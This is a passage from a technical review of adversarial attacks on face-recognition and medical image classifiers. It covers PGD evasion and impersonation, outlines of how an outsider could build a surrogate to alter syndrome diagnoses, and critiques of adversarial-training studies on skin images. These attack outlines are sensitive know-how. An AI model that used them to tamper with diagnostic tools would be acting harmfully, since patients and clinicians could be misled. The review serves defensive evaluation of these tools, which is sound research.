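A face-recognition system accepts two pictures as the same person if the cosine is above a threshold. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a picture so that it no longer matches its owner. In an impersonation attack, the altered picture matches somebody else. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call the first kind obfuscation. Both can use PGD with the cosine in place of the usual loss. If f(x) is the vector for picture x, and u is the vector stored for its owner, an evasion step is

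xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓ cos(f(xᵗ), u)))

For impersonation, the attacker puts the other person's vector in place of u and changes the minus sign to a plus.

Evasion should be easier. GestaltMatcher's original vectors have 320 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.06 of zero. Almost any large change to a photograph's vector therefore moves it away from the person shown, but very few changes move it towards a particular stranger.

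Undefended face-recognition networks fail badly against an attacker with access to their gradients. *FaceGuard* (2020) lists six attacks with high success rates against ArcFace, including FGSM and PGD. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that outsiders often have such access, because designers seldom publish their models' parameters. Their doubt is reasonable for bank or airport systems, but less so for a syndrome matcher built on a public network.

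In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) tested the harder case, in which the attacker can't see the target. They computed perturbations on a public ArcFace network and used them against four systems that competition entrants had built to resist attack. The table gives the success rates for the two gradient-based attacks. PI-FGSM concentrates its noise in local patches, and SI-FGSM computes the gradient on several rescaled copies of the picture so that the perturbation transfers better. The clean error is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects matching pairs as often as it wrongly accepts strangers.

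| System and its defence | Clean error | Evasion, PI-FGSM | Evasion, SI-FGSM | Impersonation, PI-FGSM | Impersonation, SI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma, blurring | 4.1% | 40.6% | 14.0% | 19.8% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent-0, image restoration | 12.9% | 27.6% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1, image restoration | 13.1% | 30.5% | 21.9% | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC, adversarial training | 39.2% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

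Evasion clearly transferred, at least for the first three systems. The impersonation results are weaker than they look, because the Gradient Ascent systems wrongly accept about 13% of strangers at their equal-error threshold even without an attack. If the organisers used a similar threshold for the attacks, SI-FGSM impersonation had no effect on these systems. This fits Hirano and colleagues' finding that targeted patterns for skin images failed to transfer between networks.

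Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion did more damage than impersonation across all teams, but the adversarially trained system is an exception. That system also came last overall, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training because it had hardly learned to recognise faces. Its error on unaltered pairs was 39.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The two most damaging attacks changed the photographs so visibly that a geneticist would reject them at a glance. A grid of black lines over the face defeated the systems in 54% to 73% of attempts, and corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values did so in 82% to nearly 100%. The paper gives no perturbation budget for the two subtler attacks, so readers cannot compare their strength with that of the attacks on skin classifiers.

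In another part of the competition, entrants wrote programs to detect altered pictures. The best program missed 0.2% of the altered pictures but wrongly flagged 3.5% of the unaltered ones. If a clinic received 10,000 pictures, ten of them altered, such a program would probably catch all ten but also raise about 350 false alarms.

### Would the attack survive the change of task?

These results make it likely that someone with the weights could move a patient's vector a long way, but they don't establish whether the diagnosis would change.

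Geremek and Szklanny placed a linear classifier on top of ArcFace. To compare the scores of any two syndromes, it multiplies the ArcFace vector by a list of weights w. An attack that moves the vector by Δv shifts this comparison by w·Δv. If the attack only makes the patient look like a different person, it may move the vector mostly at right angles to w, leaving the diagnosis unchanged. The 84% accuracy shows that the ArcFace vectors contain a direction w useful for diagnosis, but nobody has measured how much of a typical evasion attack points along it. An attacker who knew w could shift the vector along w directly.

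An outsider could estimate w by training a surrogate. Sümer and colleagues published links to more than 3,500 photographs of people with 11 syndromes and of unaffected people. An outsider could combine these photographs with a public ArcFace network to build a surrogate that shares most of its layers with a system like that of Hustinx and colleagues. No entrant in the competition is known to have been that similar to the attackers' network, so the competition's transfer rates may understate this risk.

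The scarcity of patients with rare disorders could make those disorders easier to hide but harder to fake. Hustinx and colleagues worked with 5,995 patients and 449 disorders. The 204 more common disorders had about 25 patients each on average, while the 245 rarer ones had between two and six. Like GestaltMatcher, their system finds a new patient's nearest neighbours among these earlier patients. To hide a rare disorder, an attacker may only have to move the picture away from two or three earlier patients, but to make a healthy person appear to have that disorder, the attacker has to move it close to one of those same few patients.

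Averaging makes the attack harder. The system of Hustinx and colleagues makes four versions of each picture (in colour and in grey, each also mirrored), passes them through three networks, and averages the resulting 12 distances to each earlier patient. If an attacker can fool only the public face-recognition network, and raises its four distances by 0.6, the average rises by only 0.2. The grey versions can also weaken perturbations that raise one colour and lower another, because the two changes can cancel in the conversion to grey. An attacker who knows this can include every version and network in the calculation, but has to spread the same perturbation budget over more targets.

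DeepGestalt cuts the face into regions, runs a separate network on each, and averages the results. A perturbation that covers the whole face could affect all of the networks, but a sticker or patch might affect only one or two.

The ranked list of 30 syndromes makes it harder for an attacker to hide a syndrome, because 30 others have to rank above it before it drops off. But the list also makes it easier to introduce a false suggestion, because a syndrome in any of the 30 places may be enough to prompt a genetic test.

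### Sensitivity without an attacker

Studies of ordinary photographs show that classifiers' predictions change easily. *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* (Patel, Othman and colleagues, 2024) examined whether smiling affects the diagnosis of genetic syndromes. Textbooks often describe people with Angelman and Williams syndromes as smiling, but not people with Noonan syndrome or 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The researchers took a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large face-recognition dataset and trained it on 3,484 photographs covering 11 syndromes and unaffected people. They also edited 32 faces to reverse the expression and asked 56 clinical geneticists to diagnose them. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on real photographs and the geneticists' accuracy on the edited ones.

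| Syndrome | Classifier, not smiling | Classifier, smiling | Geneticists, typical expression | Geneticists, opposite expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelman | 69.4% of 111 | 83.2% of 346 | 41.3% | 35.7% |
| Williams | 83.3% of 276 | 92.3% of 247 | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Noonan | 79.6% of 226 | 64.1% of 39 | 60.3% | 53.6% |
| 22q11.2 deletion | 84.0% of 425 | 78.8% of 160 | 60.7% | 50.0% |

The classifier did better when the facial expression matched the textbook description of the syndrome. The abstract says that expression made no significant difference for Noonan syndrome. This is true of the classifier's probabilities, but its accuracy fell significantly, by more than 15 points, on smiling photographs, of which there were only 39.

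The edited faces matter because people who smile in photographs may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as age. A generative network first rebuilt each face and then changed its expression, so both versions contained the same kind of artificial traces. The classifier's average probability for the correct syndrome fell from 0.94 to 0.85 when the network added a smile to faces with 22q11.2 deletion, and from 0.73 to 0.60 when it removed the smile from faces with Angelman syndrome. It didn't fall for Williams syndrome, where the geneticists' performance fell most. Patel and colleagues used only eight faces per syndrome, but they show that a harmless change can lower the classifier's confidence, and that a person checking its answer may have trouble with different faces.

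An attacker could use the same kind of editing to search for the worst change. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used PGD to alter recognisable attributes of a face. ArcFace was the most robust network tested, yet adding or removing glasses was highly effective at making it match the wrong person. The method tended to go wrong on children's faces, which is an obstacle to attacking syndrome tools because doctors often use these tools on children.

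DeepGestalt's output is already unreliable as a sign of disease in healthy people. Pantel and colleagues gave it photographs of 323 people without a syndrome, matched to their patients by age, sex and ethnicity. Fragile X syndrome was among its 30 suggestions for 82% of these people, and each of 16 other syndromes appeared for more than half. The top score averaged 0.27 for people without a syndrome and 0.47 for patients, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and the area under the ROC curve was only 0.72.

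Geremek and Szklanny submitted 200 control photographs to Face2Gene, the application that runs DeepGestalt, and 31% received a suggestion labelled "high" or "medium". Someone who wanted a false suggestion for a healthy child could therefore just try a few unaltered photographs. Any future attack study should use these results as its baseline, because if researchers counted an attack as successful whenever fragile X appeared on a healthy person's list, the success rate would be around 82% even without altering the photographs.

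Pantel and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on DeepGestalt's whole list of scores, and the area rose to 0.89. The list evidently contains more information than its top score, but the new classifier recognised only 7 of 19 people with Klinefelter syndrome as having any syndrome. It would also give an attacker another component to fool.

### Adversarial training on facial expressions

No published syndrome classifier seems to have been adversarially trained. The closest experiment classified facial expressions, which matter for judging pain or palsy but are not diagnoses. In *Deep Learning for Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, Agustin, Purwidiantoro and Rahmadi (2024) trained MobileNetV2, a small network, to recognise seven expressions in CK+, a set of pictures of 123 people.

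They made two altered versions of the data, one using FGSM with a budget of 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels) and the other changing a single pixel in each image. To save computation, they stored the altered images and trained on them together with the originals. The examples therefore stayed fixed while the network changed, much as in Hirano and colleagues' retraining on skin images, which made this closer to ordinary training on a larger data set than to adversarial training.

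Agustin and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 96.95% to 98.81%, but the two figures may not be comparable. The seven categories contain 981 pictures. A fifth of them is 197, and 191 correct answers out of 197 give 96.95%. A fifth of the original and altered pictures together is 589, and 582 correct answers out of 589 give 98.81%. This match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the second test set mixed original and altered pictures. If so, a picture could have been in the training set while its nearly identical altered copy was in the test set. The random split also allowed pictures of the same person in both sets.

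The evidence for robustness is even weaker. Under FGSM, the retrained network classified one happy face correctly with a budget of 0.03 but incorrectly at 0.04. The paper reports no robust accuracy for the whole test set and no PGD attack. It also reports that even very large budgets didn't change the prediction for pictures from another data set. The paper treats this as a strength, but Athalye and colleagues list it among the warning signs of gradient masking.

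Adversarial training did worse in a second experiment on faces. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) studied how someone might link a photograph to an anonymous genome by predicting visible traits such as sex from the face. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.025, the sex classifier did worse than random guessing on unaltered pictures. Classification is easiest with only two categories, so this looks like failed training, perhaps for lack of data, rather than the usual loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. The same could happen to syndrome classifiers, which have fewer pictures per category and many more categories.

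### Photographs that identify the patient

The same study suggests one reason why such experiments are rare. A facial photograph identifies the patient, which a close-up of a mole seldom does, and can also disclose a genetic condition. Removing the name does little to protect the patient's privacy. The GestaltMatcher Database, which Hustinx and colleagues used, therefore admits researchers only after a committee has reviewed their application. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for facial phenotyping that draws on this database, includes privacy analysis and the generation of synthetic faces.

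These restrictions protect patients, but they also prevent most outsiders from checking a robustness claim on the data behind it. Commercial tools are even harder to test. Geremek and Szklanny had to submit their pictures to Face2Gene by hand. An attack that needs thousands of queries would therefore be impractical for an honest researcher, and each query would send a patient's portrait to a company.

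Researchers could still run a first direct test with public material. They could start from a public ArcFace network, train it to classify syndromes on the photographs that Sümer and colleagues list, and attack it with PGD at one, two and four grey levels. They should record how often the correct syndrome loses first place and how often it drops off a short list, with random noise of the same size as a control. With only 11 syndromes, the list would be far shorter than DeepGestalt's, so the test would not show how hard it is to push a syndrome out of the top 30.

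## How much robustness adversarial training adds

Researchers have measured how the same skin-image classifier performs under attack with and without adversarial training, but nobody seems to have done this for syndrome classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) compared five network designs on dermoscopic images. Dong and colleagues tested three designs with a larger perturbation budget. *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) limited the ℓ2 norm of the training perturbations instead of the max norm. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (Sadik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used images of five skin diseases and included a vision transformer (ViT). Gerhart and Iyangar reported percentage changes but no accuracies.

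In the table, the figure before each arrow is for ordinary training and the figure after it is for adversarial training. Accuracies are percentages, and budgets are in grey levels unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Pictures | Network | Training budget | Test attack | Tested only with the training attack? | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neethunath and colleagues | ISIC, 2 categories | ConvNeXt | 2 | Part of AutoAttack, 4 | No | 87.7 → 82.3 | 12.7 → 73.8 |
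| | | DenseNet-121 | 2 | same | No | 89.6 → 70.2 | 0.3 → 47.0 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 2 | same | No | 88.9 → 60.2 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| | | EfficientNet-B2 | 2 | same | No | 88.0 → 46.5 | 0.0 → 7.4 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 2 | same | No | 85.2 → 70.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Dong and colleagues | ISIC 2017, 3 categories | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 8 | AutoAttack, 8 | No | 69.6 → 62.4 | 0.0 → 31.8 |
| | | MobileNetV2 | 8 | same | No | 57.3 → 50.6 | 0.0 → 23.2 |
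| | | ResNet-18 | 8 | same | No | 60.0 → 52.0 | 0.1 → 20.9 |
| Li and colleagues | HAM10000, 3 categories | Three larger networks, average | ℓ2, 0.3 | PGD, 20 steps | Almost (also FGSM, one-step and iterative) | 75.8 → 70.4 | 12.0 → 63.1 |
| | | Three lightweight networks, average | ℓ2, 0.3 | same | Almost | 70.8 → 67.8 | 12.6 → 61.4 |
| Sadik and colleagues | 5 skin diseases | ViT | not stated | PGD | Yes | 94.4 → not given | 27.6 → 90.0 |
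| | | ResNet-50 | not stated | PGD | Yes | 94.2 → not given | 70.0 → 81.6 |
| | | VGG16 | not stated | PGD | Yes | 84.0 → not given | 54.4 → 82.6 |
| Gerhart and Iyangar | ISIC 2020 | ResNet-50 | not stated | not named | Not stated | 12% lower | 58% fewer successful attacks |

The highest figure in the last column, 90.0%, comes from one of the weakest tests. Dong and colleagues' results look far less impressive but are the most trustworthy in the table.

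### Five networks, four of them badly trained

Neethunath and colleagues used 3,297 dermoscopic images (1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant) and kept 660 for testing. They trained each network against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of two grey levels, then attacked it with a budget of four.

Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows features from vision transformers, by 61 points. DenseNet-121 gained 47 points, ResNet-50 gained 28, EfficientNet-B2 gained 7 and MobileNetV2 gained almost nothing. The last two are built to run efficiently, and Neethunath and colleagues conclude that such designs are exceptionally hard to defend.

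Under attack, every adversarially trained network except ConvNeXt was less accurate than a classifier that labels every image benign. Such a classifier would be right on about 55% of the test set, and no perturbation could change its output.

The results on unaltered pictures suggest that training itself went wrong. The area under the ROC curve was 0.452 for ResNet-50 and 0.393 for EfficientNet-B2. Both are below 0.5, which means the networks gave a benign lesion a higher cancer score than a malignant one more often than not. ResNet-50's accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) imply that it recognised only about 74 of the roughly 300 malignant lesions.

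Three of the networks became more accurate when attacked with FGSM. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 82.7%, DenseNet-121's from 70.2% to 85.6% and EfficientNet-B2's from 46.5% to 80.8%. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose under PGD, to 66.2%. Ordinary robustness cannot explain these gains, because an attack is supposed to raise the loss.

One possible explanation is that the networks learned to recognise the perturbation instead of the lesion. FGSM and PGD both use the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern they add can reveal the label. A network that learns to rely on this pattern may do badly on clean pictures, which don't contain it.

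Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages collected during training. If the training batches contained only attacked pictures, the averages would suit those pictures, and the network would rescale clean ones wrongly. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 all use batch normalisation in their standard forms. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which treats each picture separately, so it would not have this problem. Neethunath and colleagues discuss neither explanation, and their results can't separate the two.

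They credit ConvNeXt's success to its larger filters and transformer-style blocks, and suspect that depth-wise separable convolutions make the efficient networks fragile. These convolutions filter each feature map separately and then mix the results, which saves computation. But ConvNeXt also uses depth-wise convolutions, so they can't fully explain the fragility.

The five networks also differ in size, depth and normalisation, and each was trained once, so the benchmark shows only that one ConvNeXt run succeeded where four other runs failed. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by giving ConvNeXt small filters or replacing its layer normalisation, and repeat each run several times.

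MobileNetV2 also did much better in other studies than in the benchmark. Dong and colleagues trained it to 23.2% robust accuracy with three categories and twice the test budget, compared with 0.15% in the benchmark. Li and colleagues' lightweight networks, which included MobileNetV2, gained an average of 49 points under PGD, compared with 51 for their larger networks. Small networks may be somewhat harder to defend, but the training procedure probably caused the near-total failure in the benchmark.

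Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness rises with a network's capacity. Their largest network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, was the most robust, but MobileNetV2 was more robust than ResNet-18, which has about three times as many weights. The training method can also change the ranking. A variant of adversarial training called HAT raised robust accuracy to 34.7% for Wide-ResNet and 27.3% for MobileNetV2, but lowered it to 12.5% for ResNet-18, from 20.9% with standard adversarial training.

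### How far to trust the ConvNeXt figure

Neethunath and colleagues say they tested with the "gold standard" AutoAttack suite, but their settings list only two of its four attacks, APGD-CE and Square Attack. They label the results "Auto-CE", so it is unclear whether these include Square Attack.

This matters less when there are only two categories, because the cross-entropy loss then depends only on the gap between the two scores. Attacks on the loss and attacks on the gap therefore change the image in the same direction, unless the scores are so large that the loss's gradient rounds to zero. Attacking the gap directly would rule out that problem with almost no extra work.

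ConvNeXt's other results show no obvious gradient masking. Its accuracy was 81.2% under FGSM, 78.6% under PGD and 73.8% under the partial AutoAttack, so the stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as expected. PGD and APGD-CE both raise the same loss, and the five-point gap between them shows that 20-step PGD missed some successful perturbations. APGD-CE may have missed some too, so the 73.8% is best treated as an upper limit on robust accuracy. Even so, masking is unlikely to account for most of the 61-point gain.

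ResNet-50 scored 82.7% under FGSM but 27.9% under the stronger attack. Testing with weaker attacks alone can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

### A smaller gain with better evidence

Dong and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at four budgets. With ordinary training, the network classified 8.5% of the pictures correctly at a budget of one grey level, 2.4% at two, 0.8% at four and 0.1% at eight. With adversarial training, it classified 47.9%, 43.7%, 35.5% and 20.9% correctly. The adversarial training used a budget of eight grey levels, but the gain was largest at two, where it was about 41 percentage points.

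They also tried several attacks on the adversarially trained network. At eight grey levels, its accuracy was:

- 25.5% under FGSM
- 23.5% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients
- 22.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between scores
- 22.4% under PGD
- 20.9% under AutoAttack

Gradient masking is unlikely here because the single-step attack was the weakest and the gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. AutoAttack's targeted loss needs scores for four categories, and Dong and colleagues don't say how they adapted the attack to three. The attacks' results were close, which makes this omission less worrying.

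At the largest perturbation budget, the adversarially trained network still misclassifies four images out of five. Adversarial training also helps less against an attacker who can't see the network's weights. When Dong and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on MobileNetV2 and used them against ResNet-18, the ordinary three-category network kept 58.5% accuracy at one grey level, while the adversarially trained one kept 51.9%. At that size the perturbations hardly hurt the ordinary network, which was more accurate to begin with. At eight grey levels the adversarially trained network was more accurate, with 47.5% against 38.5%.

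The results were very different with two categories. The same kind of attack at eight grey levels cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 21.2%, while the defended network kept 58.1%. Dong and colleagues suggest that boundaries between several categories differ more from one network to another, which makes perturbations harder to transfer. A developer who keeps the weights secret could therefore gain a great deal or almost nothing from adversarial training, depending on the diagnostic task.

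Computing time may explain why so many studies test no attack stronger than PGD. On the ISIC images, Dong and colleagues needed 40 seconds for PGD and about 24 minutes for AutoAttack. That is 36 times as long, but still very little compared with the time needed to train a network.

### Giving each picture its own budget

Li and colleagues argue that one budget for every picture is wasteful. A picture near a decision boundary may cross it under a small change, and training on the result can distort the boundary. A picture far from any boundary could take a larger change. Their method, called DPAAT, measures how much the attack raises each picture's loss and compares this with the average for the batch. It then adjusts the picture's budget by

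γ = ε · |ΔL − ΔL_avg| / ΔL_avg

where ΔL is the rise in loss for that picture and ΔL_avg is the average rise. Suppose the budget is 0.3, the attack uses all of it, and the average rise is 0.4. A picture whose loss rises by 0.6 has γ = 0.15, so its budget shrinks to 0.15. If the loss rises by only 0.2, the budget grows to 0.45. DPAAT also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture.

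The test covered six networks and 299 pictures from each of three categories: melanoma, benign keratosis and moles. For the larger networks, standard adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 12.0% to 63.1%. DPAAT, which uses individual perturbation budgets, raised it to 65.5%, so most of the gain comes from adversarial training itself.

The training budget makes these figures look better than the others in the table. If the images were the common 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values would change each by about a fifth of a grey level. The attack can concentrate its budget where it does the most damage, but this is still a much easier test than changing every value by four or eight grey levels.

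The defended networks had identical accuracy under 20 and 50 steps of PGD, so more steps would probably not have lowered it further. However, Li and colleagues used no gradient-free or surrogate attacks, and their two other attacks, FGSM and its iterative version, depend on the same gradients as PGD. Gradient masking is therefore possible, though the results show no particular sign of it.

### A recovery to 90 per cent

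Sadik and colleagues report the largest recovery. PGD cut their ViT's accuracy from 94.4% to 27.6%, and adversarial training brought it back to 90.0%. They conclude that adversarial training can make initially fragile transformers highly robust.

The setup doesn't support either half of that conclusion. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 70.0% accuracy under the attack, whereas PGD reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.9% in the five-network benchmark. Sadik and colleagues set out to compute perturbations on the ViT and test whether they transferred to the other networks. If the ResNet-50 and VGG16 figures come from perturbations computed on the ViT, the ViT looked weakest because it was the only network attacked directly.

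The 90.0% figure has a similar problem. A fair test requires recomputing the perturbations against the retrained network, and Sadik and colleagues don't state that they did this. They write that the defence works on "previously misclassified perturbations", which suggests they may have reused the old ones. If so, the result shows that the retrained ViT resists perturbations computed for the original, but an attacker with the new weights would have no reason to use those.

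Even if they did recompute the perturbations, they tried no other attack and did not state the perturbation budget. A recovery this large could come from gradient masking, a very small budget or real robustness. Testing the model with Square Attack and a surrogate attack would help distinguish these explanations.

### Combining training with input cleaning

Gerhart and Iyangar report that adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks by 58%. They don't state how often attacks succeeded beforehand, so we can't calculate robust accuracy from this figure. Training took about 1.8 times as long as normal. Using ten-step PGD on every image would have taken about eleven times as long as normal, so they probably used single-step attacks for most images or perturbed only some of them.

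Their best defence adds three kinds of cleaning: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; median filtering, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood; and feature denoising, which smooths values inside the network. They report that it blocked 72% of adversarial inputs and kept 89% of the original accuracy on clean images. They describe the latter as a drop of just 3%, but keeping 89% of the original accuracy means losing 11% of it.

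Cleaning is also a known cause of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reported attacks that work around similar defences. Gerhart and Iyangar report no such attack on their filters, so accuracy may have risen from 58% to 72% because the attacks did not account for the filters.

An older study shows how loosely researchers once tested this defence. Purohit, Attari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences for Skin Cancer Classification*, shrank HAM10000 pictures to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a small network to 70.19% accuracy. FGSM lowered this to 57.21% and PGD to 37.69%. The PGD budget was 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, a plainly visible change. The undefended network still got more than a third of the pictures right, which suggests the attack was poor. The researchers then added stored adversarial examples for 20% to 80% of the training pictures. They found that PGD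 examples worked better than FGSM ones, but contradict themselves on whether a mixture was better still.

### Larger changes and other norms

Studies on skin images have tested whether adversarial training helps outside its training budget mainly by raising ε. The best evidence is the ConvNeXt result, where accuracy at four grey levels, twice the training budget, was only 8.5 points below clean accuracy. The benchmark includes no larger budget, so it can't show where the protection ends.

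Dong and colleagues adversarially trained one chest X-ray network with a perturbation budget of four grey levels and another with a budget of eight, then attacked both with PGD at eight. The area under the ROC curve was 0.304 for the first and 0.355 for the second. Exceeding the training budget lowered the area by about 0.05, but both networks ranked patients worse than guessing would.

Attacks that use a different norm from the one used in training are a harder test. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 76 grey levels if nothing else changes, whereas training with a max-norm budget of two grey levels never changes any value by more than two. Conversely, a max-norm attack that changes all 150,528 values by four grey levels has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, some 20 times the budget that Li and colleagues used in training.

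Li and colleagues tested their ℓ2-trained networks with iterative FGSM, which they describe as a max-norm attack. After 20 steps, the larger networks had an accuracy of 54.0% with standard adversarial training and almost zero without it, so some protection carried over. However, they give no separate perturbation budget for this attack. With this training, accuracy had been 59.8% after ten steps, so a longer attack might have lowered it further. No published study seems to have tested max-norm training against an ℓ2 attack on skin images.

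### Patches, rotation and colour

Nobody appears to have measured how adversarially trained skin classifiers handle visible patches, deliberate rotation or colour shifts. The attacks of these kinds described earlier all targeted networks without this training. Square Attack doesn't fill this gap because its squares stay within the same small budget as every other perturbation, whereas a pasted patch can replace pixel values completely.

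Rotation falls outside the budget because it moves edges, which can change individual pixels by far more than two grey levels. If the edge of a mole separates a pixel value of 80 from one of 180, a slight turn of the camera that moves the edge by one pixel changes a value there by 100 grey levels, although the mole looks the same. Training against changes of two grey levels does not directly train the network to handle this. Training on rotated pictures would, and they take much less computation to produce than adversarial ones.

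In *Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism*, Wang, Li and Shen (2022) argue that certified defences fail against colour-based attacks. These defences prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a classifier's answer, but that size is often tiny, and a change of colour can easily exceed it. The evidence they cite comes from a study of detectors for computer-generated faces, and they did not test any colour attacks on skin images.

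The argument about size also applies to adversarial training. A warmer lamp might add 15 grey levels to every red value, more than seven times the training budget of the five-network benchmark. The lamp might still not change the diagnosis, because a uniform shift isn't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. A proper test would search for the most damaging colour shift and compare it with the shifts that ordinary lamps and cameras cause.

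Colour changes in training may help against pixel attacks too. *CAMEO* (2026) changes the skin tone around a lesion but keeps the lesion's structure. Without this method, the network that was most accurate on clean pictures fell from 84.8% to 8.5% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.01. Training with the colour changes improved accuracy at every budget up to 0.05. These budgets apply to rescaled pixel values, and with the usual ImageNet rescaling, 0.01 is only about half a grey level. FGSM is also the weakest of the standard attacks, so the gain might not hold under PGD.

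### Removing the perturbation first

Wang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and try to clean each picture before it reaches the classifier. They make copies at a quarter, half, one and two times the original size. They add a little random noise to each copy to break up the adversarial pattern, then remove noise and average each copy with those of neighbouring sizes. After several rounds, they return the copies to the original size and average them.

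The noise removal looks for a picture x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ |x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| + |x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| + (γ/2)(x′ᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²

Here x is the noisy picture, i and j give a pixel's position, and γ is now a weight the designer chooses. The first two terms penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term penalises differences from the noisy picture.

For a row of four values, 100, 104, 100 and 104, with γ = 1, leaving the values unchanged gives a penalty of 12, the sum of the differences between neighbours. Changing them all to 102 gives a penalty of 8, so the method flattens the ripple. For the values 100, 100, 180 and 180, the penalty is 80 if they are left unchanged and 3,200 if they are all changed to 140, so the method keeps a strong edge almost unchanged.

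Wang and colleagues tested image cleaning on the eight categories of ISIC 2019. AutoAttack with a budget of two grey levels cut an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.0% to zero, and cleaning the images restored it to 64.3%. At six grey levels, cleaning restored it to 53.6%. The method needs no retraining, and it also raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 attacked through a surrogate model from 31.2% to 57.7%. However, it lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images to 69.1% or 65.7%, depending on the settings.

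At two grey levels, accuracy on the cleaned images was 56.8% after FGSM, 62.3% after PGD and 64.3% after AutoAttack. FGSM is the crudest of the three attacks but did the most damage, probably because Wang and colleagues computed every attack against the classifier alone and then cleaned the images. Cleaning seems to disrupt the stronger attacks' patterns, which are finely fitted to the classifier, more easily than FGSM's larger, blunter changes.

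An attacker who knew about the cleaning could use the methods Athalye and colleagues developed to get around filters and random changes, but Wang and colleagues report no such attack. Their figures can't be compared with those of Dong and colleagues, who attacked each defended network directly. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of cleaning rounds with the size of the perturbation, using five rounds for changes of up to two grey levels and three for changes of up to six. A clinic wouldn't know in advance how large an attacker's changes could be.

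This method also would not stop the colour shifts that Wang and colleagues raise as an objection to certified defences. If an attacker adds 15 to every red value, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same, so the cleaning step has nothing to remove and passes the shifted colour on to the classifier.

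## What adversarial training does to ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of every skin classifier in the previous section that had before-and-after figures. The smallest average loss was about three percentage points. The largest was over 40, but that network's training had probably gone wrong. Even careful adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and the leading explanation is that many of the patterns an attacker can reverse are useful for the diagnosis.

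### Useful patterns that a faint change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number, such as how irregular a lesion's outline is. Suppose y is +1 for a melanoma and −1 for a benign lesion, and the feature f is scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The feature is useful if

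E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

In other words, f tends to be positive for melanomas and negative for benign lesions. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the diagnosis on unaltered images but not under attack. Suppose a fine texture f averages +0.3 for melanomas and −0.3 for benign lesions, and a faint perturbation can shift it by 0.5. With the label y set to +1 for melanoma and −1 for benign, an attack lowers the expected value of y · f from 0.3 to −0.2, so the texture points to the wrong diagnosis. If the lesion's outline is equally informative but the same perturbation can shift it by only 0.05, the expected value for the outline falls only to 0.25, and it remains useful.

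Adversarial training discourages the network from using texture, so accuracy on unperturbed images falls if texture contains information about melanoma that the outline doesn't.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. In one version of the experiment, they picked a random category for each picture, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that category, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on unaltered test pictures with the correct labels. The visible content barely helped predict the new labels, so the network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

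They also built a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. To replace each picture, they took an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for it as for the original. A network trained on these new pictures in the ordinary way was much harder to attack. But it was also less accurate on natural images, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out.

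Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, because another researcher had constructed examples that don't exploit those features.

### A task where no classifier can have both

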